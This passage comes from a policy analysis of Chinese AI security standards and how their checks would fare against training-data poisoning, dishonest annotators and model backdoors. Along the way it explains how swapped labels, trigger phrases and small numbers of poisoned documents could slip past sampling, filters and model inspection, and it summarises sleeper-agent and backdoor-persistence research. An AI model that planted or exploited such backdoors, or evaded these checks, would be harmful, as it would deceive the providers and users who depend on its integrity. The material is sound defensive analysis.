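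*守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a recent attack on Mercor, which supplies annotation services to leading AI developers. Four terabytes of data, including training material, were put up for auction on the dark web. This was theft rather than poisoning, but an intruder who can copy a supplier's training data may also be able to change it.

Open-source datasets get less scrutiny. A provider that downloads one must comply with its licence and record its name and the organisation behind it, but usually has no seller to give commitments. The content checks still apply, but the required records could look normal even if someone had uploaded an altered copy of a well-known dataset under the original name.

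Clause 4 o) might help with this, depending on its meaning. Providers *shall* carry out a 真实性评估 of their training data, which could mean assessing whether the content is true or whether the data is genuine. The first meaning is perhaps more likely, because the 2023 Interim Measures use the same term, 真实性, in their duty to make training data more truthful. If the clause is about true content, the forum tutorial passes, because its code works as described. If it is about genuine data, the provider would have to check that a dataset really came from its supposed author, and the altered copy might fail.

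The assessor does not have to settle the question. The expected result is only that the provider carried out an assessment, whatever it found. A year after the standard took effect, Chen and Wang of Nankai University were still calling for better standards for verifying the authenticity of data, the credibility of its sources and the provenance of datasets.

GB/T 45652 has one binding check for deliberate falsification, which applies to fine-tuning data in specialised fields. Providers collecting such data *shall* set up a checking mechanism, and *shall* identify and deal with wrong statements, hidden misdirection, and fabricated or tampered content. The assessor samples the collection records for evidence that providers did this.

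Pang Wenbo, who teaches AI at a Beijing vocational university, told Zhang and Wang that labelling a tumour as inflammation in CT scans, or the reverse, confuses a model trained on them. Pang was describing honest mistakes, but a saboteur could mislabel scans deliberately. A specialist who checked the scans against the patients' pathology results would have a fair chance of noticing. The rule does not cover pre-training data, which is much larger and comes mostly from strangers.

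### Dishonest annotators

The second standard issued that day, GB/T 45674, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), covers the people who label data. Its overview lists data poisoning among the main security problems, along with theft, leaks and risky output. The 2024 draft's overview, in CSET's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2025), did not mention data poisoning. Unlike GB/T 45652, the final annotation standard has no optional assessment items. The assessment has four parts, and an organisation fails a part if it misses any expected result in it.

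Annotators often compare several answers to the same question, and training then makes the model less likely to produce the answers they mark as bad. In an example from one of the annexes, a user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city. The good answer describes the Forbidden City and the Great Wall, while the bad one advises against Beijing and recommends Nanjing. If a dishonest annotator swapped the two labels often enough, the model would learn to recommend Nanjing. Swapping them only when the question contained a particular phrase could create a backdoor.

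GB/T 45674 divides labeling work among labelers, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks. A labeler *shall not* also review in the same task, a rule that also appears in TC260-003 and GB/T 45654. The draft of GB/T 45674 was stricter and barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final wording apparently allows one person to both label data and arbitrate, and so to settle a dispute over their own labels.

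The rules for annotation platforms would help against outsiders, former staff and people who cover their tracks badly:

- Organisers *shall* regularly assess the platform's security and fix any vulnerabilities they find.
- They *shall* keep logs detailed enough to trace how data was processed, and the assessor carries out some typical operations to see whether the logs record them correctly.
- Where annotators work together on site, organisers *shall* control entry to the area. Where they work remotely, organisers *shall* secure their devices and connections.
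- When annotators leave, or lose their qualification over a security problem, organisers *shall* withdraw their access to the tools and data. (The draft required this only for the second group.)

The draft allowed annotators to open only the data for their own tasks. The final standard has no equivalent of this useful restriction, so an annotator on a badly configured platform might be able to change a colleague's labels. The logs should show who did it, unless that annotator also administers the platform and can edit them, and no clause requires tamper-proof logs.

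Verification is the other main defence. If organisers check the results by hand, they *shall* pick checkers at random from annotators who did not work on that batch, which makes it harder for a dishonest annotator to arrange for a friendly checker. Organisers can also have software check the labels first and people check a sample of its findings. For each correction they *shall* record the original and corrected content, who was responsible for each, and the times. An investigator could use that log to spot an annotator whose labels kept needing correction, or a corrector who kept making good labels worse.

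The strength of the check depends on the type of label. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label (an example used to teach the model safer answers), and organisers must discard a batch if more than 5 percent of its safety labels fail. For functional labels, which teach the model to do its job, they only have to inspect a sample from each batch, and the standard sets no sample size. Suppose an annotator hides 20 swapped labels in a batch of 10,000 and a checker samples 200 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

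1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The annotator therefore has about a two-in-three chance of escaping inspection, and a checker who does see a swapped label still has to recognise it as wrong. The recommended minimum share of safety labels also fell, from 30 percent of fine-tuning annotations in the draft to 3 percent of all annotations in the final standard. A provider can follow the final recommendation while reviewing only 3 percent of its labels individually and checking a sample of the other 97 percent.

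These rules would probably stop a lone annotator who crudely poisons many labels, or a former employee who still has a password. Two colluding insiders, one labelling and one reviewing, would have a much better chance of succeeding, especially with functional labels. The standard requires training and examinations for annotators but no background checks. Whoever writes the annotation rules may be best placed to do damage, because honest annotators would follow a malicious instruction and honest reviewers would check their work against it.

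## The 2025 duty to inspect models for backdoors

If a dishonest annotator gets swapped labels past the reviewers, the next chance to catch the problem is in the trained model. GB/T 45654, issued on the same day as the two data standards, requires providers to inspect the model for backdoors. Clause 5.1 c) uses "shall" both for the inspection and for dealing with anything it finds, and both are mandatory in the standard's own assessment. But the assessor only reads documents, so a provider with a weak inspection method can pass as easily as one with a good one.

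### What clause 5.1 c) requires

In CSET's translation of SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the clause begins, "The model shall be regularly inspected for the existence of backdoors." Providers who identify a backdoor risk *shall* promptly deal with the backdoors they find, for example by fine-tuning or machine unlearning. The Chinese original, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses 应 (shall) for both requirements, so the translation does not exaggerate the duty.

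The standard defines seven terms, but "backdoor" is not one of them. The clause presumably applies to any hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, whether it came from poisoned data, edited weights or malicious training code. That would make it broader than the poisoning clause in GB/T 45652, which concerns only data.

The standard doesn't define "regularly" either, so a provider could inspect every release or only once every two years. TC260's draft guide on using AI securely, from January 2026, is more specific. It would have organisations that use AI for major decisions check it for backdoor attacks before deployment and repeat their safety tests every year. The guide is non-binding, but it would also cover organisations outside the scope of GB/T 45654, such as a bank that uses a model internally.

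The duty falls on the company that provides the service, even if it didn't develop the model. A provider that runs its chatbot on a downloaded open-weight model can examine the weights, but one that sends users' questions to another company's model over the internet can only test the model by its answers. The standard applies the same duty to both. It also omits the rule in TC260-003 that a public service built on another company's foundation model must use a filed one. The registration procedure is still written for services that use a filed model, but within GB/T 45654 the provider's own inspection is the only check for backdoors in a model it got from someone else.

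This clause is formally voluntary, but filing gives companies a practical reason to follow it. The number of filings was growing fast when the standard took effect. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025, which brought the total to 748.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Engineers can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on good examples. If they know the odd comment that makes the coding assistant write a security hole, they can prepare a few thousand examples in which sound code follows it. The model gets these wrong at first, so training changes the weights to reduce the bad behaviour. Without knowing the comment, they can only train on ordinary code. The model already handles that well, so the error is small, training barely changes the weights, and the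 backdoor may well survive.

Machine unlearning (遗忘学习) aims to leave a model as if it had never seen certain examples. The surest way is to train it again from scratch without them, which is very expensive for a large model. A cheaper approximation reverses the usual training step for the bad examples. If L_bad is the model's error on the poisoned examples and L_good its error on ordinary ones, each step is

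θ ← θ + η∇L_bad(θ) − η∇L_good(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at reproducing what the attacker taught it, while the minus sign preserves its other abilities. Engineers need to know which examples the attacker planted, and the URLs and batch labels that GB/T 45652 requires would help identify them. If someone edited the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to unlearn, but engineers who know the trigger could create some by entering it and saving the model's answers.

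An inspection may suggest that a model probably has a backdoor without revealing the trigger. The wording of the clause is awkward in that case, because a backdoor "risk" sets off the duty but the provider only has to deal with backdoors it has "discovered". Going back to an older version of the model would be safer than fine-tuning without knowing the trigger, and the clause allows it, since the two remedies it lists are only examples. The clause doesn't require providers to inspect the model again after the repair or to warn other companies whose applications use the model.

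The Interim Measures already prescribed a similar remedy for illegal content. According to Han Kun's summary, providers who find such content must deal with it promptly and train the model further to eliminate it. A tester can check that repair by asking the same question again, but checking a backdoor repair this way requires knowing the trigger.

### What changed from the May 2024 draft

The draft that TC260 posted for comment on 17 May 2024, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), did not require providers to inspect models. It mentioned "backdoor attacks" once, in a "shall" clause on monitoring user input, alongside injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. Providers would have been monitoring for someone using a backdoor, but if the trigger were an odd comment in a piece of code, a filter that didn't know the trigger would treat the comment as harmless.

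The final version has the provider examine the model instead. This is an improvement because the provider can do it before anyone uses the trigger. The drafters also deleted backdoor attacks from the monitoring clause, which is a pity, since the two checks would complement each other. However, the attacks listed there are only examples, so a provider that learns of a trigger would still have good reason to watch for it.

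Two protections that the draft had kept from TC260-003 also disappeared: the binding supply chain assessment and the recommendation that chips support secure boot, in which the hardware verifies software before starting it. Secure boot was the closest thing in the draft to a check that a file is genuine before it runs.

The final annex on assessment has a method for each group of clauses, whereas the draft annex covered only training data, the model's answers and its refusals. The drafters also moved the 90 percent pass mark for output from the annex into a "shall" clause. CSET's editors highlight the procedures on personal information and copyright in their summary of what the final version adds, but they don't mention backdoors.

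### How an assessor judges the inspection

Under B.2.2.1 of the annex, the assessor reads the provider's technical plans and training records. The plans must include measures for detecting and handling backdoors, and the records must show that both were done. A provider that lacks either fails the whole item on model training, which also covers content safety and code audits. (GB/T 45652 makes the equivalent item on poisoned data optional.) The annex is informative (non-binding), so a provider could propose a different assessment method.

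Read literally, the annex calls for records of how backdoors were handled, even from a provider that has never found one. A note that the inspection found nothing is presumably enough, though an inspection that missed a backdoor would produce the same note.

The table compares this with the annex's test for illegal, discriminatory or otherwise risky output.

| | Risky output | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
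| Test material | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | None specified |
| Updating the material | At least monthly | None specified |
| What the assessor does | Has people judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software judge the answers to at least 1,000 | Reads plans and records |
| Pass mark | At least 90 percent of answers free of the risks | Plans and records exist |

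The standard also sets thresholds for refusals. The assessor draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

These content tests can't replace a backdoor inspection. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, and a tester who tries a million at random has about a 1 in 125 million chance of finding the right one. Even if the trigger appeared in a few test questions, the model could still pass, because 100 bad answers in 1,000 are acceptable. A backdoor could also make the model write code with a security hole, which does not obviously fall under any of the 31 risks.

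A serious inspection therefore has to involve more than asking the model questions. In February 2026 Microsoft released research on detecting backdoors in open-weight language models, which it presented as groundwork for a scanner that could check models at scale. The assessor would accept either a scan of every release with such a tool or a single test in which engineers typed in fifty strange phrases and wrote up the result.

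GB/T 45654 does not list the types of trigger to look for, so a provider may search only for the easy ones. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static backdoors, which respond to a fixed word or phrase, from dynamic ones, which respond to something more abstract, like a writing style or sentence structure. Its example of a static trigger is the word "sudo" in the middle of an online comment. A search for suspicious words might find that, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds to any question in formal, old-fashioned prose.

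Attackers could read such a list and choose something else, and a fixed public test would soon go out of date. But the standard could have measured the inspectors without publishing any triggers. For example, an assessor could give the provider's team twenty small models, ten of them with planted backdoors. If the team identified seven of the ten and wrongly flagged one clean model, its detection rate would be 70 percent and its false alarm rate 10 percent. This test would expose a team that couldn't find any backdoors, but a good score would not prove that the team could find one in the real model, which is larger and might hide something subtler.

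### Audits, separation, updates and backups

Several other "shall" clauses make it harder to plant a backdoor or easier to recover from one. Most come from TC260-003, but the new annex shows what an assessor expects to see.

The assessor checks that the company's rules require regular audits of frameworks and code, and that the audit records exist. An auditor can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, because they are billions of numbers with no readable instructions.

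Under the annex, providers can separate the training environment from the one where the model answers users either physically, such as with different servers that share no hardware, or logically, such as with different virtual networks that have restricted connections. Neither method protects against an engineer who works in the training environment.

The provider organises another in-house assessment after each important update, and the assessor checks that each one was recorded. The standard doesn't define "important". If a company treats a small round of fine-tuning as routine, an insider could use it to add a backdoor without triggering a new assessment. The annex also doesn't require the backdoor records to identify which version of the model the provider inspected, so a company could show an assessor last year's inspection of weights it no longer uses.

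The clause on backups emphasises keeping the business running and doesn't specify how long providers must keep old copies. If a backdoor goes unnoticed for a year and the provider keeps only six months of copies, every copy will contain it.

The final standard added a clause on models that run on a user's device, such as a phone. It calls for providers to activate the service through official channels, fix security vulnerabilities in the model, for example by pushing patches, and repeatedly remind users who haven't installed a major update. Providers could use these updates to replace a backdoored model on millions of phones, but an attacker who took over the update channel could also use it to send a backdoored model to every phone. The clause does not require the phone to check who made the update.

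### What hashes and signatures would add

GB/T 45654 doesn't require anyone to hash or sign a model's weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. If the developer publishes its model's hash, a provider that downloads a copy can calculate the copy's hash and compare the two. If they differ, the copy is damaged or someone has altered it.

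Checking a model file against its published hash doesn't help if an attacker controls the download page and can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't make a valid signature for an altered model. But the user needs a reliable way to get the public key, or the attacker could replace that too.

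Tools for signing models were very new when the standard came out. In the same month, Google (2025) launched the first stable version of a model signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google said the library would let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. The tools' novelty may help explain why the drafters left signatures out, but hashes were already a routine way to check downloaded software.

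Hashes would also make the existing assessment more meaningful. If the backdoor records included the hash of the inspected model, an assessor could check in minutes whether it matched the hash of the model now in use. The CAC could also ask for the hash at filing, which would tie the filing number to a particular file as well as a name. Providers would have to record a new hash after every round of fine-tuning, because legitimate changes also alter the hash.

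Neither measure would have stopped the dishonest annotator. If a developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into its model and then signs the model, the signature is still valid and every customer receives the backdoor. Signing protects against changes made after the developer has finished, so providers would still need to inspect the model for problems introduced earlier.

### The Sichuan association standard

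A provincial body, the Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association, has gone further on several of these points. It published T/CSAS 0029, *Requirements for security of artificial intelligence data*, in November 2025, and the standard took effect on 29 December. It applies to anyone who handles AI data, including model data, so it would cover a manufacturer that trains a model for its own production line.

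Unlike GB/T 45652, the standard defines poisoning data (投毒数据). The term means false, misleading or harmful information that someone deliberately or maliciously injects into training data, causing the model to produce wrong, biased or malicious output. An annex defines a backdoor attack as one in which an attacker embeds a trigger pattern in training data and the model otherwise works normally. Another entry covers backdoors in AI agents, where the trigger corrupts the intermediate steps of a task.

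The Sichuan association uses "shall" for several checks that the national standards recommend or omit:

- Organisations review public data to make sure that nobody has poisoned or tampered with it.
- They obtain base models through authorised channels and keep the proof.
- They assess base models for attacks such as parameter tampering, which means altering the weights, and gradient perturbation, which means interfering with the adjustments made during training.
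- They deploy only model updates that they have verified and authorised, and record what changed in each version.

The rule on updates addresses insider tampering, since an insider would need someone's approval to replace a file of weights, but it doesn't specify how to verify an update. The standard calls for cryptographic and checking techniques to protect the integrity of model evaluation, and for digital signatures or similar techniques when preparing data, but it doesn't explicitly require signing the weights.

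It also names a "data contamination detection rate" (数据污染检出率) as an example of a security indicator, without setting a minimum. The definition is ambiguous. Suppose an attacker planted 100 of the 10,000 samples in a dataset, and the organisation's software finds 60 of them. The rate could be 0.6 percent, the share of the whole dataset that the software flagged, or 60 percent, the share of the planted samples that it found. Only the second figure indicates how good the software is. To calculate it, the organisation needs to know how many samples were planted, which in practice means running a trial with samples it planted itself.

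One clause might create an opening for attackers. Under it, a deployed system should start a model update automatically when the model's performance drops or its inputs change. An attacker could flood the service with unusual inputs to trigger an update and try to get poisoned samples into the new training data. The standard requires organisations to screen the samples and test the updated model both offline and in use, so the attacker would still have to get past those checks.

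T/CSAS 0029 is unlikely to affect many models. It is a voluntary standard from a provincial body, drafted by two Chengdu universities, a laboratory, two companies and a law firm, none of which is a major model developer. Its print run was at most 200 copies. The standard contains no assessment methods and lists GB/T 45654 only in its bibliography, so an organisation that adopts it does not take on the national duty to inspect models for backdoors.

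## Whether the required checks would find an attack

None of these standards sets a minimum share of attacks that its checks should catch. A rough estimate from experiments published since 2024 is that the checks would catch few small, careful attacks. If someone hid a backdoor in a few hundred web pages, the random sampling in GB/T 45652 would almost certainly miss it, and the content filters would probably let the pages through. The provider would then depend on inspecting the finished model, and there is still little evidence that this works.

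### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. The assumption was reassuring for large models, because even 0.1 percent of their data is a huge amount of text to plant. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights.

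The researchers trained larger models on more text, as developers would in practice. The standard amount was 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of N tokens it is

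exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Each model continued 300 test passages, with and without the trigger. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest one's.

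A likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in the training data of it complying when a request ended with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work.

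The main experiment was limited to a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach and mostly useful for disruption. The team put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so it did not test whether a filter would have removed them. It also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant.

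### A more harmful backdoor

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a real attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 to train models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

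The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the fully trained agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text | Rare string |
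|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean version averaged 58.3 percent.

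But this attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the text, which is far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts with the rare string, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run and is noisy, since a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8 percent.

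So the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. One that does something complicated and has to survive post-training may need thousands of documents or more to work reliably. That might still be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27 percent of one common training dataset.

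Percentages do matter for the crudest kind of poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupted. The rise follows an approximate power law, roughly

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^α

where C and α depend on the model and its training. An attacker who wants to do a given amount of general damage therefore has to corrupt more text as the dataset grows. Random sampling is much better suited to finding this kind of poisoning than a small targeted attack.

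### Sampling a billion documents

Suppose a developer has collected one billion documents and an attacker wrote 250 of them. Under the assessment in GB/T 45652, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), people check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole training set. The chance that they see even one of the attacker's documents is

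1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. For an even chance of seeing one, they would need to read about 2.8 million documents. At one a minute, that would take a single reader about 23 working years. Zhang Xi, a professor of cyberspace security in Beijing, says manual inspection is neither feasible nor cost-effective at the scale of modern training data, as Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, reports.

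Software also has to check at least 10 percent of the data. That is 100 million documents, about 25 of which would be the attacker's, with a negligible chance that none would be. However, the software uses keywords and classifiers to detect safety risks such as subversion or discrimination, so the 25 documents count against the provider only if the software flags them as one of those risks.

The pass marks wouldn't help find the attack either. The provider passes if at least 98 percent of the software's sample is free of safety risks, so up to 2 million of the 100 million documents can fail. Flagging all 25 poisoned documents would make no practical difference to the result. In the manual sample, 160 of the 4,000 items can fail. Pass marks like these can show that a dataset is mostly free of prohibited content, but a small attack hardly changes the share of items that pass.

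A bigger attack would be more likely to show up in the sample, but reviewers would not necessarily recognise it. If one document in a thousand were poisoned, the 4,000 sampled items would include about four poisoned documents, with a 98 percent chance of at least one. Each would look something like a routine technical note with one odd instruction in it, and the reviewers, who are checking for prohibited content, would probably pass it.

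### What the filters look for

Under GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45654, providers *shall* also filter all their training data before using it, so every one of the attacker's documents has to get through a filter. In principle, this is a much stronger safeguard than sampling, which can miss those documents by chance.

But the filters are as narrow as the samples. They remove illegal and unhealthy information, which covers 29 of the 31 listed risks. For text, GB/T 45652 requires lists of keywords and ambiguous terms, and a classifier that recognises private and sensitive information. Providers working in several languages *shall* build separate tools for each. The table gives my best guess at how such filters would treat different kinds of planted text.

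| Planted text | Likely result | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Passes | A check on grammar or predictability |
| Working code with a security hole | Passes | A security scanner for code |
| Plausible medical falsehoods | Mostly passes, though some may count as false and harmful information | Comparison with trusted medical sources |
| Calls for subversion after a trigger phrase | Removed | The required filter |

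The attack in the last row is probably the one Chinese regulators fear most. To teach a model to produce banned political content on cue, an attacker would normally have to plant examples of that content, which the filters are built to find. The gibberish in the 250-document experiment (first row) might not reach the training data in practice. The data team that Zhang and Wang interviewed scores all its data on grammar and would probably throw such documents out. Insecure code and well-written falsehoods are harder to catch.

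Hu and colleagues argue that a filter aimed at poison would need near-perfect recall, meaning that it would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. The failure of 100 documents in the earlier experiment gives slightly more room for hope. If an attacker plants N documents and 100 survivors are too few to do harm, the filter has to remove a share of at least

1 − 100/N

To leave only 100 poisoned documents, a filter would have to remove 60 percent of 250, 96 percent of 2,500 or 99.6 percent of 25,000. A mediocre filter could therefore stop the smallest attack that works, at least for the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who expects a filter can write more documents.

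A developer can limit the problem of false alarms by discarding every flagged document without checking it. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean ones. From the billion documents, it would flag about a million clean ones and 248 poisoned ones, so a person checking them would find about one poisoned document in every 4,000. Discarding them all would remove only 0.1 percent of the developer's data.

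Another advantage for defenders is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards with newer tools. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. If the developer finds a planted page, its recorded URL would help to find others.

### The figures that Chinese officials cite

In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that training data with 0.01 percent false text can increase harmful output by 11.2 percent. Three days later, Chen Jie (2025) repeated the figure in the popular science newspaper *科普时报* and added that 0.001 percent false text raises harmful output by 7.2 percent. Chen credited both figures only to "research", and Zou's account of the ministry's warning doesn't name a study either.

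The source is probably a 2025 Nature Medicine study of medical misinformation by Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a short official American summary. According to the technology site TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles about them, and put the articles into versions of the Pile, a widely used training dataset.

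The team then looked for the smallest dose that did harm. TechSpot reports that with 0.001 percent misinformation, more than 7 percent of the model's answers contained wrong information. This matches Chen's 7.2 percent, but it is the share of wrong answers, not an increase. The increase was smaller, according to Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the researchers as saying that vaccine misinformation at this dose "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". If they meant percentage points, a clean model would have given harmful answers about 2.4 percent of the time.

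The ministry's 11.2 percent is probably also a share of answers, at ten times the dose of false text. Either way, the figures are for medical answers, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the test questions as adversarial prompts, written to draw out harmful answers. The figures therefore don't show that 0.01 percent of false text makes a general chatbot 11.2 percent more harmful in everyday use.

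The study still suggests that the Chinese checks could miss a poisoned model. A model that gave harmful answers to 7.2 percent of questions would meet the 90 percent pass mark in GB/T 45654, even if every test question were about medicine. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. The attack was also cheap, since the 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation cost US$5 to generate.

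Unlike the gibberish experiment, this one involved no trigger, so the errors could reach anyone who asked about the subject. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which assumes that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data. That assumption was wrong for the gibberish backdoor but could well be right for misinformation. A larger dataset contains more accurate text about vaccines, which would counteract the false articles, but no more text about a secret trigger.

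Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's medical statements against a database of established facts. It caught about 92 percent of harmful answers, and roughly four in five of its alarms were correct. This is a much better test of medical accuracy than a keyword list, but it needs a trusted database for each subject and would not find a security flaw in code.

### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

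In 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved helpfully until a cue indicated that circumstances had changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares methods for detecting such models from their internal activity, gives the current year in the model's instructions as an example of a cue. A tester could run thousands of questions with a year that doesn't trigger the change in behaviour and see nothing unusual.

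One later detector examines a model's answers instead of searching for the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far an answer's meaning drifts from normal and checks whether the model's answers to a few known control questions have changed. The detector classified 92.5 percent of answers correctly with no false alarms, so all of its mistakes were backdoored answers that it missed. If half of the test answers were backdoored, it missed 15 percent of the backdoored ones.

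These results come from a single backdoored model, and the paper leaves to future work any tests on other models or on backdoors that insert insecure code. The absence of false alarms also doesn't show that they would be rare in a deployed service. A detector that raises none on 100 clean answers could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 3 percent, which would mean up to 30,000 false alarms a day on a service that answers a million questions daily.

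A detector of this kind also can't clear a model before release, because it reacts only when someone uses the trigger. A provider could run it alongside the live service, but clause 5.1 c) of GB/T 45654 requires inspection of the model itself. That inspection needs tools that examine the weights, like the scanner Microsoft has been working towards. Chinese researchers are also working on such tools. Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE to find dynamic backdoors, such as ones triggered by a writing style.

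### Whether further training removes it

GB/T 45654 suggests fine-tuning as a remedy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors in their "sleeper agent" models survived safety training, although they had implanted them by fine-tuning rather than through pre-training data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they think such training may eventually remove some backdoors.

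*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to testing the Chinese remedy when the provider doesn't know the trigger. The researchers implanted a backdoor in coding agents, fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean examples of solved programming tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for good results. The table shows how often the trigger worked at each stage.

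| Model size (weights) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 40% | 44% |

Fine-tuning cut the success rate by half or a little more, and reinforcement learning then raised it slightly. A version of the backdoor designed to persist had higher final success rates, at 74 percent in the smaller model and 81 percent in the larger one. That comparison may slightly favor the attacker, because some of the data used to prepare the attack also appeared in the developer's clean training set.

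Complete retraining is a sensible default for a provider that doesn't know a backdoor's trigger and can't accept a 40 percent chance that the trigger still works. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, goes further and calls complete retraining the only fix for harmful content in a model's weights. That is too strong as a general rule, since further training can clearly weaken a backdoor.

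Retraining, like machine unlearning, depends on finding the poisoned documents. Even a search for a known trigger may not find them. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data. In such a case, investigators would have to rely on provenance records and other signs that the documents belong together.

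A provider that does know the trigger can at least check whether the repair removed the backdoor, if it tries the trigger enough times. If the backdoor still works 40 percent of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail to activate it is less than 1 percent. If it works only 1 percent of the time, even a hundred independent attempts have about a 37 percent chance of missing it.

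## The national risk framework and the state laboratories, 2024–2026

Better tools for finding backdoors will make little difference unless standards drafters ask companies to use them. In September 2024, TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and responses that is one guide to what the drafters may ask for. It updated the framework a year later. The first version covers poisoning, tampering and backdoors, but most of its countermeasures would not stop an attack. State laboratories and institutes help write such texts, and some also test models. The tests CAICT describes mainly measure how a model responds to harmful or deceptive prompts, so they would probably miss a backdoor.

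### Poisoning and backdoors in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it. A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures. These are the entries that matter most for model integrity:

| Risk | Category | What could go wrong | Matching countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Inherent: data | Attackers alter data or inject errors, making the model less accurate and reliable | Truthful, diverse data from lawful sources; filtering of wrong data; rules on copyright, personal data, weapons data and exports |
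| Theft and tampering | Inherent: models and algorithms | Attackers steal or modify a model's parameters, or inject a backdoor | Secure development standards |
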